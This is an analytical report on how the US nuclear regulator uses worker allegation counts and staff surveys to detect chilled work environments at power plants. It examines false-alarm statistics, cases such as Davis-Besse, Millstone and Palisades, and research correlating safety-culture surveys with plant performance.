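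The NRC's *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station* (2025) documents a case of fear at the plant, but it dates from 2023, when the plant's allegation count was unremarkable. On 28 March 2023, during a refuelling shutdown, a reactor operator told colleagues to skip a checklist for confirming that 177 drain valves were closed. The valves were open, and when operators carried out a planned test, at least 1,200 gallons of reactor water ran out in about six minutes and sprayed at least two workers in the face. A senior operator who knew the cause blamed broken hoses for ten days. He later told investigators that fear of a particular senior manager's anger had kept him from giving a full account.

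Nobody told the NRC's inspectors about the event, and they learned of it on 5 April by following up information they had picked up at the site. Even after the senior operator corrected his account, the company estimated that the water would have taken one to eight hours to drain to a dangerous level, when the real figure was about 15 minutes. The NRC rated the safety significance as very low because operators had several other sources of water. *Coverup of 2023 Quad Cities Accident Confirms Independent Nuclear Power Oversight Needed* (Lyman, 2025) called the event a significant precursor to a major accident.

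The NRC received three onsite allegations about Quad Cities that year, a typical number for a site, and no plausible version of the rule would have flagged it. This was not quite a failure of the rule, since one operator's fear doesn't mean the whole department was chilled, but it shows that fear can distort a safety record without affecting the count. The NRC learned of the problem in other ways and carried out a special inspection of the work environment in August 2023. The company had addressed the inspection's findings by the time the count jumped in 2024. The attention may have made workers more willing to call the NRC, which would make the high count partly a good sign, but the published record doesn't show whether this happened.

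In July 2025 the NRC (2025) announced a legally binding agreement with the owner, Constellation, over the drain-down and its concealment. Constellation must commission an outside assessment of safety culture at Quad Cities and survey staff across all its plants. The two operators received violation notices and no longer work there. The agency had also begun a special inspection in May 2025, after staff found that workers had failed to reopen certain valves after a test, according to another NRC release (2025). Onsite allegations fell to 3 in 2025, and there was 1 in the first half of 2026. NucNet reported that the NRC placed five reactors below its top performance category for 2025, none of them at Quad Cities or Saint Lucie.

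### How often chance would trigger the rule

If all sites were equally healthy and allegations arrived independently, at an average of three a year per site, the yearly number at each site would follow a Poisson distribution, with a probability of e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k! for exactly k allegations. A one-reactor site would then have a 3.4 percent chance each year of receiving the 7 or more allegations needed to cross its threshold, so it would do so about once in 30 years. A two-reactor site, which needs 10 or more, would have a 0.1 percent chance. The NRC's list has 18 one-reactor sites and 32 two-reactor sites, so about two sites would cross their thresholds by chance every three years, nearly all of them one-reactor sites.

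Actual allegation counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, where the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. In 2024 the mean across the 54 operating sites was 2.8 and the variance was about 10. Most of the excess variance came from Saint Lucie and Quad Cities, but even without them the variance was about one and a half times the mean.

A site's allegation count can be high for several ordinary reasons. One angry worker may file several allegations, or a manager's bad decision may prompt five people to call. Outages, when a plant shuts down for refuelling and repairs, bring in many contractors, and at Saint Lucie 80 percent of the contractors' allegations coincided with an outage. Some sites have higher counts year after year.

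Construction has the largest effect on allegation counts. The NRC lists the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia separately from the two older ones, and the new pair had more onsite allegations in 2021 than Saint Lucie did in 2024.

| Onsite allegations | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
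| Vogtle, new reactors | 24 | 38 | 28 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The number of allegations at Vogtle fell steeply as the builders finished and left. Some of those allegations may have reflected a poor environment, but a construction site has far more workers than an operating plant, and they do different work, so the median for operating plants is a poor basis for comparison.

A negative binomial distribution, which is like a Poisson but allows for clustering, gives a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.5, a one-reactor site crosses the review threshold by chance 6.6 percent of the time and a two-reactor site 0.9 percent, which is about one and a half false alarms a year across the country. On the same assumptions, some two-reactor site would reach 11 allegations about one year in eight, so the rise at Quad Cities could have been chance. The odds against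 a count of 20 at any given site would still be several hundred thousand to one.

One or two false alarms a year seem acceptable, since each requires some interviews and a few pages of analysis from the NRC. Missed cases are more worrying, and the rule has two weaknesses. First, it is very lenient with the largest sites. From 2020 to 2024, the four three-reactor sites averaged about three onsite allegations a year, compared with two at one-reactor sites. That is about 50% more, but the rule allows three-reactor sites twice as many before requiring a review. No three-reactor site had more than 9 in any of those years, and in 2024 it would have needed 14 to trigger a review.

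The rule also has no lower limit. Eight operating sites had no onsite allegations in 2024, when a Poisson distribution would predict about three such sites. Seabrook in New Hampshire had one allegation between January 2020 and June 2026. An average one-reactor site would have had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting no more than one in the first five of those years, so Seabrook's count is about as surprising as Quad Cities' 11. Seabrook may have an excellent internal channel, or its managers may fix problems before anyone gets annoyed. But a site where everyone had given up on reporting would have the same record, and the rule gives the staff no reason to check whether that has happened.

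### The 2025 counts and errors in the tables

The 2024 edition is the latest on the NRC's list of *Allegations Annual Reports*, and there seems to be no public report for 2025. The monthly tables contain enough to apply the rule anyway. Onsite allegations at the listed reactor sites fell from 155 to about 133, and the median fell from three to two, again leaving out sites with none. The thresholds drop to 4.5, 6 and 9, and five sites cross if one classifies them by number of reactors: Columbia and Palisades with 8 each, Hatch with 7, Wolf Creek with 6 and River Bend with 5. (Palisades, in Michigan, was preparing to restart that year after a long shutdown.)

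The NRC received fewer allegations in 2025 but flagged more sites, because the median is a small whole number and a drop from three to two lowers every threshold by a third. At a median of two, a one-reactor site crosses the threshold with 5 allegations. A Poisson distribution with a mean of two would produce 5 or more about 5 percent of the time. Averaging over several years would make the thresholds steadier.

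Small corrections can also matter when the thresholds are this low. In the NRC's January 2026 table, Palisades had 9 onsite allegations for 2025, Quad Cities had 4 and Wolf Creek had 5. By June, those 2025 counts had changed to 8, 3 and 6. River Bend would drop off the list if the agency reclassified a single allegation.

Some of the tables are also mislabeled. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* for September 2026 is footnoted as covering only onsite sources. But its figures for 2022 to 2025 differ from the onsite figures and are almost identical to those in the NRC's June 2026 table of allegations from all outside sources. Farley in Alabama, for instance, has 9 allegations for 2023 in the September table but 5 in the onsite table. Anyone applying the screening rule to the September figures would count members of the public as plant workers.

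A second error could mislead readers about Saint Lucie. One version of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* for June 2026 lists seven allegations there, which would mean that the agency had taken formal action on each one, such as issuing a violation or an order. The numbers appear to cover all substantiated allegations, whether or not any action followed. Another NRC table with the same title and date lists only three reactor sites, Columbia, Hatch and Quad Cities, with one allegation each. Saint Lucie's absence from that table fits what is known about the site, where the NRC confirmed that the operations department was chilled but issued neither a violation nor a chilling effect letter.

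## Plants where the work environment went wrong

At Saint Lucie, the NRC followed up on a rising number of allegations and found a chilled department before any serious accident. Allegation counts were less useful at four other plants. In early 2002, the NRC screened the previous year's allegations and did not single out Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid had by then eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, allegations rose for about three years before the NRC sent a chilling effect letter. At Palisades in Michigan, allegations rose about a year before a 2026 inspection found two chilled departments, but the workforce had also grown several times over, which could explain the rise. At Millstone in Connecticut in the 1990s, the NRC already knew about one of the worst practices, so a count would have added little.

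### Millstone

The licence for Unit 1, one of Millstone's three reactors, forbade moving used fuel from the core to the storage pool until 150 hours after shutdown, because the fuel needed time to cool. Crews often started sooner. They also routinely moved the entire core, although the plant's safety studies assumed that only part of it would go into the pool, and the heat exceeded what the cooling system was designed to handle. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) cites a 1993 company document on the practice. Lochbaum, who then ran the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the NRC also knew about it and tolerated it on a "no blood, no foul" basis until its inspector general identified the violations.

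All three reactors shut down in early 1996. Unit 3 stayed idle for more than two years and Unit 2 for more than three. Unit 1 never restarted. The repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner, Northeast Utilities. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million, then a record.

The owner, NRC inspectors and an independent contractor investigated separately, and all found that problems had piled up because workers feared retaliation if they reported them. The NRC fined the company for individual acts of retaliation that the agency had substantiated. It also ordered the company to hire an independent firm to oversee its employee concerns program. This reduced managers' control over the main alternative to reporting concerns through the chain of command.

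In a 1997 survey, 11 percent of the workforce said they knew of colleagues who would not take a concern to that program. Asking about colleagues is sensible because people are reluctant to admit their own fear. But several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind, so the figure doesn't measure the share of workers who were afraid.

A modern count of allegations would have been hard to produce for Millstone's worst years, because the NRC had no software for tracking the source of each allegation until October 1996. The count might not have helped anyway. NRC staff had not acted on the refuelling violation itself, and a high number of allegations probably would not have prompted them to act unless it led outsiders to ask questions.

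### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, the company operating the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found severe corrosion in the reactor vessel's steel lid, or head. Operators add boric acid to a reactor's cooling water to help control the reactor. If the metal tubes that pass through the head crack, water can seep out and evaporate, leaving the acid behind. The acid can then corrode the steel, according to an NRC fact sheet. At Davis-Besse, it had removed nearly six inches of metal and left about a quarter of an inch, according to Lochbaum. If that layer had failed, the loss of water could have caused an accident worse than the one at Three Mile Island.

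Some of the warnings were in the company's own files. According to the working notes of an NRC task force (NRC (2002)), an internal problem report from 1996 was among the plant's ten oldest open reports before anyone resolved it. Some reports will always be older than the rest, so this one's age would have alarmed only someone who knew what it was about. The notes also mention that several people who helped clean the deposits off the head didn't raise any issues.

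Lochbaum quotes the NRC's later comparison of Davis-Besse with Millstone. Employees at Millstone kept quiet because they feared retaliation, while employees at Davis-Besse raised issues that managers left uncorrected for long periods. Management at Davis-Besse repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection, which Lochbaum blames on cost and the pressure to restart quickly after outages. The age of unresolved reports was a better clue to this problem than a survey only about fear or a count of internal reports, either of which could have missed it.

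Two days after the discovery, the NRC's Agency Allegation Advisor submitted the annual review of allegations. Baker (2002), in *Status of Allegation Program*, chose ten sites, including Saint Lucie, for closer study because of their onsite allegations. Davis-Besse was not on the list. Baker also reported that the national total had fallen fairly steadily since 1997, and attributed much of the fall to companies that had learned to deal with concerns internally. That may have been right for most plants, but a year with few allegations at a plant where managers ignored concerns would also have lowered the total.

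Davis-Besse's absence from the list limits how high its 2001 count could have been. According to the NRC's *Status of Allegation Program* for 2002, the staff selected a site that year if its count was more than three times the median, or if it was more than twice the median and had risen by half in a year. If the staff used the same criteria for 2001, and the median was four as it was in 2002, Davis-Besse had at most 12 onsite allegations. A count of 9 to 12 was possible only if it had not risen by half from the year before.

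Davis-Besse had 27 allegations in 2002, nearly seven times the median and only one fewer than Indian Point's two reactors, which had the most of any selected site. The damage was discovered about nine weeks into the year, so most of the allegations probably came afterwards, when a long repair was under way and workers had more reason to think that someone would listen. An overseer who relied on the count would have had a strong warning, but probably after everybody already knew about the damage.

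Other evidence should have worried the NRC sooner. During the 2000 refuelling outage, a resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor vessel head. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the task force concluded the NRC had failed to integrate information it already had into its assessments of the plant. According to Lochbaum, the agency regarded Davis-Besse as perhaps the safest plant in its region and had moved oversight resources elsewhere. A low allegation count would have given nobody a reason to question that belief.

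By late 2003 the owner had replaced the head and finished the other physical repairs, but the NRC would not let the reactor restart until the company had made more progress on safety culture. A survey of the workforce by an outside firm gave these results, which Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, reports:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| I feel free to raise concerns with management | 70% agreed |
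| Management does not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns | 21% disagreed |
| Management wants concerns reported and listens willingly | 67% agreed |

Lochbaum's 2017 report gives a much less worrying figure for 2003, when 7 percent of workers said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. This is compatible with 30 percent not saying they felt free to speak, if many workers were neutral or unsure, but an overseer who saw only the 7 percent would have worried much less than one who saw the 30 percent. Neither figure comes from the years when the corrosion was developing, so they can't show whether a survey would have given a warning in time.

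Lochbaum points out that the NRC's own employees gave similar answers to roughly comparable questions. Of those employees, 69 percent were willing to use the agency's formal procedures for disagreement, and 61 percent thought they could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear. Lochbaum concludes that the NRC has a poor safety culture too. But many large organisations might get such answers, in which case 70 percent is not a very distinctive sign of trouble.

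The reactor restarted in March 2004, on condition that the owner pay for an independent assessment of safety culture every year for at least five years. In 2005 the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million, which was still the agency's largest fine when Lochbaum wrote in 2017. The NRC did not change its rules on work environments. According to the NRC, a team of its senior managers proposed in September 2002 that the agency require every licensee to maintain a safety conscious work environment, but the Commission rejected the proposal in March 2003.

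### Wolf Creek

Wolf Creek gives more support to counting allegations. On 19 August 2013 the NRC sent the plant a chilling effect letter, partly because allegations had increased since 2010. The allegations included 19 concerns about the work environment, along with claims of harassment, intimidation or discrimination. Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant* reports that the NRC had not substantiated many of the allegations but considered the types of concern informative in themselves.

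An investigator may be unable to prove that a manager punished a particular worker, but it seems reasonable to treat 19 concerns about the work environment as evidence about the mood at the plant, whether or not each one is true.

The NRC also had evidence from a dismissal and from staff interviews. Enercon, a contractor at the plant, had dismissed a man who was putting up a fence around a building that houses safety-related water equipment. He complained that he was dismissed for raising safety concerns, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration agreed in May 2013, although Enercon appealed. NRC inspectors interviewed staff and in July reported clear signs of improvement overall but a problem in the quality department. Members of its quality assurance group, whose job is to check other people's work, did not feel free to raise safety concerns through their managers or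 the corrective action program.

The rising count of allegations indicated that something might be wrong at the site. The inspection interviews traced the problem to one group and showed improvement elsewhere. But the letter came about three years after the rise began and only three months after the retaliation finding. That finding and the interviews might have been enough to prompt the letter without any rise in allegations.

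By January 2014 the company had appointed a new chief executive. One of its managers told the NRC that the company had been trying to raise standards and had not gotten the balance right in quality assurance. In follow-up interviews, members of the group said that barriers were gone. The interviews are encouraging, but they took place only about five months after the letter, while the NRC was still watching.

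### Palisades

Palisades shut down in 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, has spent several years preparing to restart it. It would be the first US reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning. The NRC received one allegation about the plant from outside the agency in 2022, one in 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and twelve in the first nine months of 2026. Those figures come from the mislabelled September table, so they include allegations from people who don't work at the site. The NRC's table of onsite sources has lower numbers in most years.

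| | 2022 and 2023 together | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outside sources | 2 | 3 | 8 | 12 (to September) |
| Onsite sources | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 (to June) |
| Employees | About 220 after shutdown | 360 | 570 to 600 | No figure |

The workforce figures come from Holtec and, for 2024, from World Nuclear News' *Holtec outlines progress towards Palisades restart*. They exclude contractors, who numbered about 1,000 in 2025, according to Holtec. Including them, around 1,600 people were working on the restart, about seven times the staff that remained after the shutdown.

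Eight onsite allegations from 1,600 people is 0.5 per 100 workers a year. One allegation in two years from 220 people is about 0.23 per 100, so the rate seems to have doubled. But one more allegation in 2022 or 2023 would have raised the earlier rate to 0.45 and nearly closed the gap. The earlier figure also leaves out any contractors then on site. Workforce growth could therefore explain most of the increase in allegations up to 2025. It is a weaker explanation for the first half of 2026, when six allegations in six months would be an annual rate of 0.75 per 100 workers, unless the workforce had grown again.

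The size of the workforce also determines whether the screening rule would have flagged Palisades for 2025. The plant crossed the threshold for a one-reactor site but would have fallen short of the one for a site with more than 1,000 people, and the staff's allowance for large temporary projects could also have applied to a restart. The count therefore gave early notice only if the one-reactor threshold applied without that allowance. In that case the notice came early, since the NRC's table shows seven onsite allegations by August 2025, nearly a year before inspectors arrived to examine the work environment.

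The follow-up inspection under IP 93100 began on 20 July 2026. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the chilling effect letter that followed on 13 October, attributes the inspection to information from "our baseline inspection program and other avenues." It doesn't say how many allegations there were. The "other avenues" may well include allegations, since the NRC avoids confirming that anyone at a site has made one. But routine inspection provided at least some of the information, and in its news release the NRC (2026) attributes the finding itself to the follow-up inspection. The public record shows that an inspection found a chilled work environment at a site where the number of allegations had also risen, but it doesn't clearly show that the rise led the inspectors there.

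Inspectors found that most people at Palisades felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns, but employees in supply chain and quality assurance hesitated to use all the available channels for fear of retaliation. The inspectors found no violations. They also found that the plant's leaders had had opportunities to notice the problem through the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and other sources, and that the steps taken so far had not worked.

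The inspectors could examine those internal records, while an outsider could see only the allegation table. Lochbaum had noticed the same pattern in earlier cases, and the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that the surveys and allegations behind past NRC interventions had been readily available to the owners, who played them down until the NRC stepped in. The organisation campaigns for tougher oversight, but the NRC's letter supports its claim here.

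In the letter, the NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the findings and to commission an independent evaluation of the work environment. Holtec had 30 days to send a plan that covered, among other things, whether the problem extended to other departments and how the company would measure how well its remedies worked. The NRC said it remained confident that the chilled departments would not harm the restart, because independent checks, supervisors and collaboration between departments provided further protection. This is only partly reassuring, because quality assurance is itself one of the ways a plant checks its work, and if people there keep quiet about a faulty part, the next check has to catch it.

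Holtec has continued with the restart. It began loading fuel at the end of August and announced a pause on 21 September, after a fuel assembly tilted. By 30 November it had finished loading and put the reactor into cold shutdown, as World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports. The chilling effect letter does not mention the tilted assembly, and the fact that the tilt happened in the same autumn does not show that the work environment caused it.

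The NRC had found a chilled work environment at Palisades before, in the security department in December 2013. One of its main concerns was a manager who let unqualified people hold security positions. At a public meeting the following June, a former guard told regulators that officials kept promising change but "they stay the same," according to Michigan Public (2014). Another said she believed the plant had fired her a month earlier for raising concerns about safety and excessive overtime. In July 2014 the NRC ordered the owner at the time to take five steps to improve the department's safety culture. Inspectors checked in December that it had taken them.

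Lochbaum wrote in 2017 that the NRC's interventions at troubled plants had been "both successful and sustainable." The new findings at Palisades are weak evidence against that view, because they concern different departments under a different owner, with a workforce that has largely turned over or grown since. They do suggest that an overseer should have little confidence in an old remedy once a company has changed that much.

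### Cases remembered because they went wrong

Lochbaum lists other plants where the NRC intervened over the work environment. The table combines them with Wolf Creek and the 2026 case at Palisades, but omits Millstone and Davis-Besse, where equipment problems and violations had already forced action.

| Plant | Evidence behind the NRC's intervention |
|---|---|
| Zion, Illinois, 1997 | 27 allegations from workers by July, 15 of them about discrimination or harassment |
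| South Texas, 1998 | A finding that one supervisor had retaliated against four workers |
| Salem and Hope Creek, New Jersey, 2004 | Decisions to keep running reactors with broken safety equipment |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania, 2009 | A sharp rise in allegations in 2008, after a fall in 2007 |
| San Onofre, California, 2010 | A large rise in allegations from several departments |
| Wolf Creek, 2013 | A rise in allegations, a retaliation finding and interviews |
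| Palisades, 2013 | Problems in the security department, including unqualified staff |
| Watts Bar, Tennessee, 2016 | Several control room operators alleging that managers put schedule before safety |
| Palisades, 2026 | Routine inspections and "other avenues" |

The number of allegations was part of the evidence in four of the nine cases. At San Onofre, interviews supported the concern, since nearly a quarter of the workers questioned thought management would retaliate against anyone who went to the NRC. At Susquehanna, a fall in allegations could easily have looked like recovery. Workers there had complained of a chilled environment in 2006, and the owner's own survey that year found problems in two departments. Allegations fell in 2007 but rose again in 2008.

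The list cannot show that a high count detects about half of all chilled work environments, because it includes only plants where somebody found a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 plants operate for ten years and that the work environment is badly chilled in 5 of those 500 plant-years. If 4 of the 5 had high counts, case reports would make counting look excellent. Its real value would depend on how many of the 495 ordinary plant-years also had high counts, which case reports wouldn't show because nobody writes them about ordinary years. If 40 did, only one high count in eleven would point to a real problem, compared with half if 4 did.

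High allegation counts also occur at plants that have not become known for them. According to the NRC, onsite allegations at Browns Ferry in Alabama rose from 3 in 2018 to 19 in 2019, then fell to 4 in 2020. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, they rose from 3 in 2017 to 11 in 2018, then fell to 2 in 2019. Millstone also had a later jump, with allegations from all sources rising from 4 in 2010 to 19 in 2012, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Yet Lochbaum, who was looking for safety culture failures, wrote in 2017 that the plant's later problems came from causes such as poor maintenance and deficient procedures. The jumps in allegations may have been false alarms, or they may have reflected real problems that managers fixed early.

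Deceptively low allegation counts are even harder to find. When the NRC uses allegations to decide where to interview people, it will find more chilled departments at plants with many allegations, which will make the count seem a better indicator than it is. A plant with few allegations gets onto the list only if something else exposes its problems, as corrosion did at Davis-Besse. If the metal there had lasted a few more years, the plant's 2001 record would have looked like that of a good plant with few complaints.

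Hindsight also distorts these cases. After a serious event, investigators search years of files for an ignored warning, and at a large plant they usually find one. They rarely search the files of plants where nothing happened, so we can't tell from these cases how unusual the ignored warnings were.

To measure how often allegation counts are misleading, the NRC would need to interview workers at plants chosen without regard to their counts and compare the answers with the allegations. Its regular team visits came close to this before the 2026 cuts, although the visit to Saint Lucie missed the department where workers were reluctant to raise safety concerns.

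## Staff surveys compared with plant performance

In the summer of 2010, the US nuclear industry surveyed randomly chosen workers at nearly every plant, regardless of how many allegations each plant had. Researchers then compared the answers with the plants' allegations and operating records. Plants whose workers gave less favorable answers tended to have more allegations the following year. The correlation was weak, and the survey predicted allegations better than equipment problems.

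### The 2010 survey

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) reported the comparison in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Morrow and Barnes worked at the NRC. Koves worked at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry uses to monitor its own plants. INPO owns the survey data.

The survey went to 6,333 people, about 100 at each site. Of these, 48 percent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The usable answers came from 63 sites, 97 percent of those operating, and averaged 46 per site. One of the two missing sites had asked to be left out because it was running another survey ahead of a review of its organisation.

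Workers rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 60 of the original 110 statements and grouped those that people tended to answer alike into nine factors. One factor, willingness to raise concerns, includes a statement about not being afraid to report one's own mistakes to a supervisor. Another, questioning attitude, includes a statement that people at the plant promptly identify and report conditions that could affect nuclear safety. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with eleven performance measures for 2010 and again for 2011.

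Most of the comparisons use correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. A coefficient of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, while −1 means that they lie exactly on a line and one falls as the other rises. Squaring the coefficient gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation between sites on one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other would account for. For example, a correlation of −0.36 gives a shared variance of 0.13, or 13 percent.

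| Survey score | Allegations, 2010 | Allegations, 2011 | Scrams, 2010 | Scrams, 2011 | Action Matrix, 2010 | Action Matrix, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Questioning attitude | −0.41 | −0.48 | −0.29 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | −0.16 | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.24 |

Scrams are unplanned emergency shutdowns, and a higher Action Matrix value means that the NRC is watching the plant more closely. All the correlations in the table are negative, so better survey answers went with fewer allegations, fewer shutdowns and less regulatory attention. With 63 sites, a correlation generally has to be stronger than about 0.25 to be statistically significant, meaning that one that strong would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real relationship. The overall score's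 correlation with the next year's allegations is statistically significant, but its correlation with allegations in the same year is not.

A correlation of −0.36 is useful but weak. If both measures followed a bell curve, a site in the bottom quarter on the survey would have about a two in three chance of having more allegations the following year than the typical site, compared with one in two for a site picked at random.

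Morrow and colleagues also tested all nine factors together. The factors explained 52 percent of the variance in allegations in 2010 and 48 percent in 2011, but with so few sites, nine sets of random numbers would explain about 15 percent. Adjusting for this lowers the figures to 43 and 39 percent. The adjusted figures are 12 and 6 percent for scrams, and 10 percent and zero for Action Matrix status.

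Questioning attitude contributed most of the power to predict allegations. Willingness to raise concerns added little once the other factors were included, although it is the factor closest to what the NRC means by a safety-conscious work environment. It may have added little because the factors overlap too much for the analysis to separate their effects well. In the same analysis, sites that scored higher on putting safety before production had more allegations with the other factors held constant, which seems unlikely to be a real effect.

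### How well the results hold up

The paper reports 220 correlations between ten survey scores and eleven measures in each of two years. Nearly 100 were significant, compared with about 11 expected by chance if the scores and measures were unrelated. This count overstates the evidence because many of the tests are near-duplicates. For example, the overall score and the factor for management commitment correlate at 0.98. The overall score alone gives a fairer test, and 13 of its 22 correlations were significant when chance would produce about one.

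Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain individual results. After a strict correction for 220 tests, the correlation of −0.48 between questioning attitude and the next year's allegations would remain significant, but the correlation of −0.36 between the overall survey score and those allegations would not. The plausible range for the −0.36 figure, about −0.56 to −0.12, overlaps heavily with the range for the same-year figure, so there is little reason to think that survey scores were more closely related to the next year's allegations than to the same year's.

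A bigger problem with the 2010 figures is that one unnamed site had 66 allegations, while the average was 6. The site may plausibly have been San Onofre, since the NRC wrote to its owner that March about a large rise in allegations. The published mean and spread imply that this site accounted for about four-fifths of the variance in allegations across all 63 sites. Most of the 52 percent of variance that the nine factors explained must therefore come from how well they fitted that site. The 2011 figures are more reliable because the highest count that year was 16.

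The 2011 figures have a different weakness. The researchers did not control for the number of allegations in 2010 when they used the survey to predict the number in 2011. Sites with many allegations one year often have many the next, so an overseer who already had the 2010 count might have learned little more from the survey. The allegation counts are also raw totals, not adjusted for workforce size. If larger sites tended to give poorer answers, that alone would produce some of the correlation.

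Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory and write that one survey cannot show that poor safety culture causes poor performance. They also say that nobody has established a score below which a culture is unhealthy. The average in their survey was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree." A site that scored 5.3 might have an unhealthy culture, or its staff might just be blunter.

The lack of a threshold is an old problem. *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (Alexander, 2004) describes international guidelines for assessing safety culture that contained a long list of questions but no way to draw a conclusion from the answers. The guidelines also included an instruction to avoid grading, rating or comparing plants. That may have made plants more willing to take part, but a regulator with a limited number of inspectors has to compare plants somehow.

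### Why allegations are an outcome here

The researchers assumed that a good safety culture should reduce allegations, as well as shutdowns and inspection findings. The negative correlations give that assumption some support, because sites with better survey answers should have had more allegations if high counts mostly reflected workers' trust in the system.

A high allegation count still doesn't prove that a plant is dangerous. A worker who is unhappy with management may both give low marks on a survey and call the NRC. The correlation between the two would then reflect discontent, not the condition of the plant's equipment. The much weaker results for scrams fit this reading, and the overall survey score had no significant correlation with workplace injuries in either year.

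An average relationship across plants also does not rule out individual plants where employees have been silenced. A site with poor survey answers and hardly any allegations would weaken the correlation, but it would not stand out in a table of correlations. A list of such sites would be the most useful thing an overseer could get from these data, but the published paper does not identify them because it gives only totals and averages.

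### Do allegations predict anything else?

Joe and Blackwood (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, came closer to testing whether allegations give early warning of problems. Working at the Idaho National Laboratory on a study for the NRC, they compared allegations at 64 sites from 2001 to 2004 with an NRC database of human performance problems, such as workers' errors, that the agency or the plants had documented. They used each year's allegations to predict the next year's problems, controlling for the problems already on record, and then used each year's problems to predict the next year's allegations.

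| Predictor | Outcome | Test statistic | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations, 2001 | Human performance problems, 2002 | 5.68 | p < 0.02 |
| Allegations, 2002 | Human performance problems, 2003 | 12.18 | p < 0.01 |
| Allegations, 2003 | Human performance problems, 2004 | 10.21 | p < 0.01 |
| Human performance problems, 2001 | Allegations, 2002 | 3.94 | p < 0.05 |
| Human performance problems, 2003 | Allegations, 2004 | 7.64 | p < 0.01 |

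Allegations predicted later problems in all three pairs of years. Joe and Blackwood report that problems also predicted later allegations "most of the time", and give figures for two of the three pairs. They conclude that human performance and safety culture are interrelated, but call the analysis preliminary.

The controls for the previous year make this better evidence of early warning than the 2010 survey. But the paper does not give the size of the effects, so a reader can't tell whether ten extra allegations went with one more documented problem or with twenty. The researchers also assumed that the counts followed a Poisson distribution, but allegation counts vary more than that distribution predicts. In the 2011 figures that Morrow and colleagues used, the variance was about three times the mean. A standard correction for this would divide the test statistics by three, and only the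 statistic of 12.18 would remain above the usual cutoff of 3.84. This is a rough check, since the right correction depends on how much of the variation the model already explained and on how variable the human performance counts were.

Inspections could also explain the link. If allegations lead inspectors to look harder at a site, the database will show more problems there the following year even if workers are making no more mistakes. The study is modest evidence that allegations precede recorded problems, which may not reflect how many problems the plant actually has.

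### A later study, and no real replication

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2010 comparison across US plants, although Morrow and colleagues asked for one. *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*, a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, drew on their work and on interviews with ten experts to build a new model of safety culture, but did not repeat the comparison.

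The closest study covers one contractor, which manages 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks for the Department of Energy at the Hanford site in Washington state. King and Hammond (2023) explain and reprint the research, which they did with two colleagues, in *Interpretive Guide to Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. An outside organisation, Oak Ridge Associated Universities, surveyed the workforce in 2017 and 2020, with response rates of 57 and 66 percent. The researchers compared the answers with 29 of the contractor's own performance indicators, including injuries, the backlog of unresolved problems, and emergency drills.

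The researchers concluded that safety culture and performance had significant relationships, but their correlations don't support this. Only 12 of the correlations with monthly indicators (6 percent) and 5 of those with quarterly indicators (2 percent) were significant. Chance alone should produce about 5 percent, which would be about 21 significant correlations across both sets, more than the 17 they found.

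The regressions look more impressive, but some use very little data. For the 2017 survey, the researchers fitted four survey factors to seven quarters of results. A model that flexible can fit almost any set of results, and for one indicator it explained practically 100 percent of the variance. The article also does not explain how a single survey could supply a different score for each month or quarter.

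Some of the relationships were the opposite of what would be expected. In 2020, better leadership scores were associated with more "self-revealing" problems, such as a burst pipe or a power failure. The researchers suggest that visits by senior managers distract people, or that trust in leaders makes workers complacent. Either is possible, but noise is a simpler explanation. Their advice to combine surveys with other methods is still sound, and workers' written comments on the forms were arguably more informative than the statistics. Some workers wrote that people in one department had filed safety reports to retaliate against another, which would raise the number of internal reports for a bad reason.

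The Hanford study is too weak to count as a failed replication. It followed one organisation over a few years, whereas the 2010 survey compared 63 sites at a single point in time. There is still only one good dataset on the link between survey answers and allegations.

### How surveys mislead

A survey can overstate how free workers feel to raise concerns if those who are afraid do not respond. Suppose that half of a plant's workers respond and 90 percent of them feel free to raise concerns. If only 50 percent of the others feel the same, the true figure for the plant is 70 percent. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2024) describes response rates above 50 percent as generally high enough to represent a whole organisation. That rule is reasonable when people are too busy to respond, but it works poorly when fear keeps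 them from responding.

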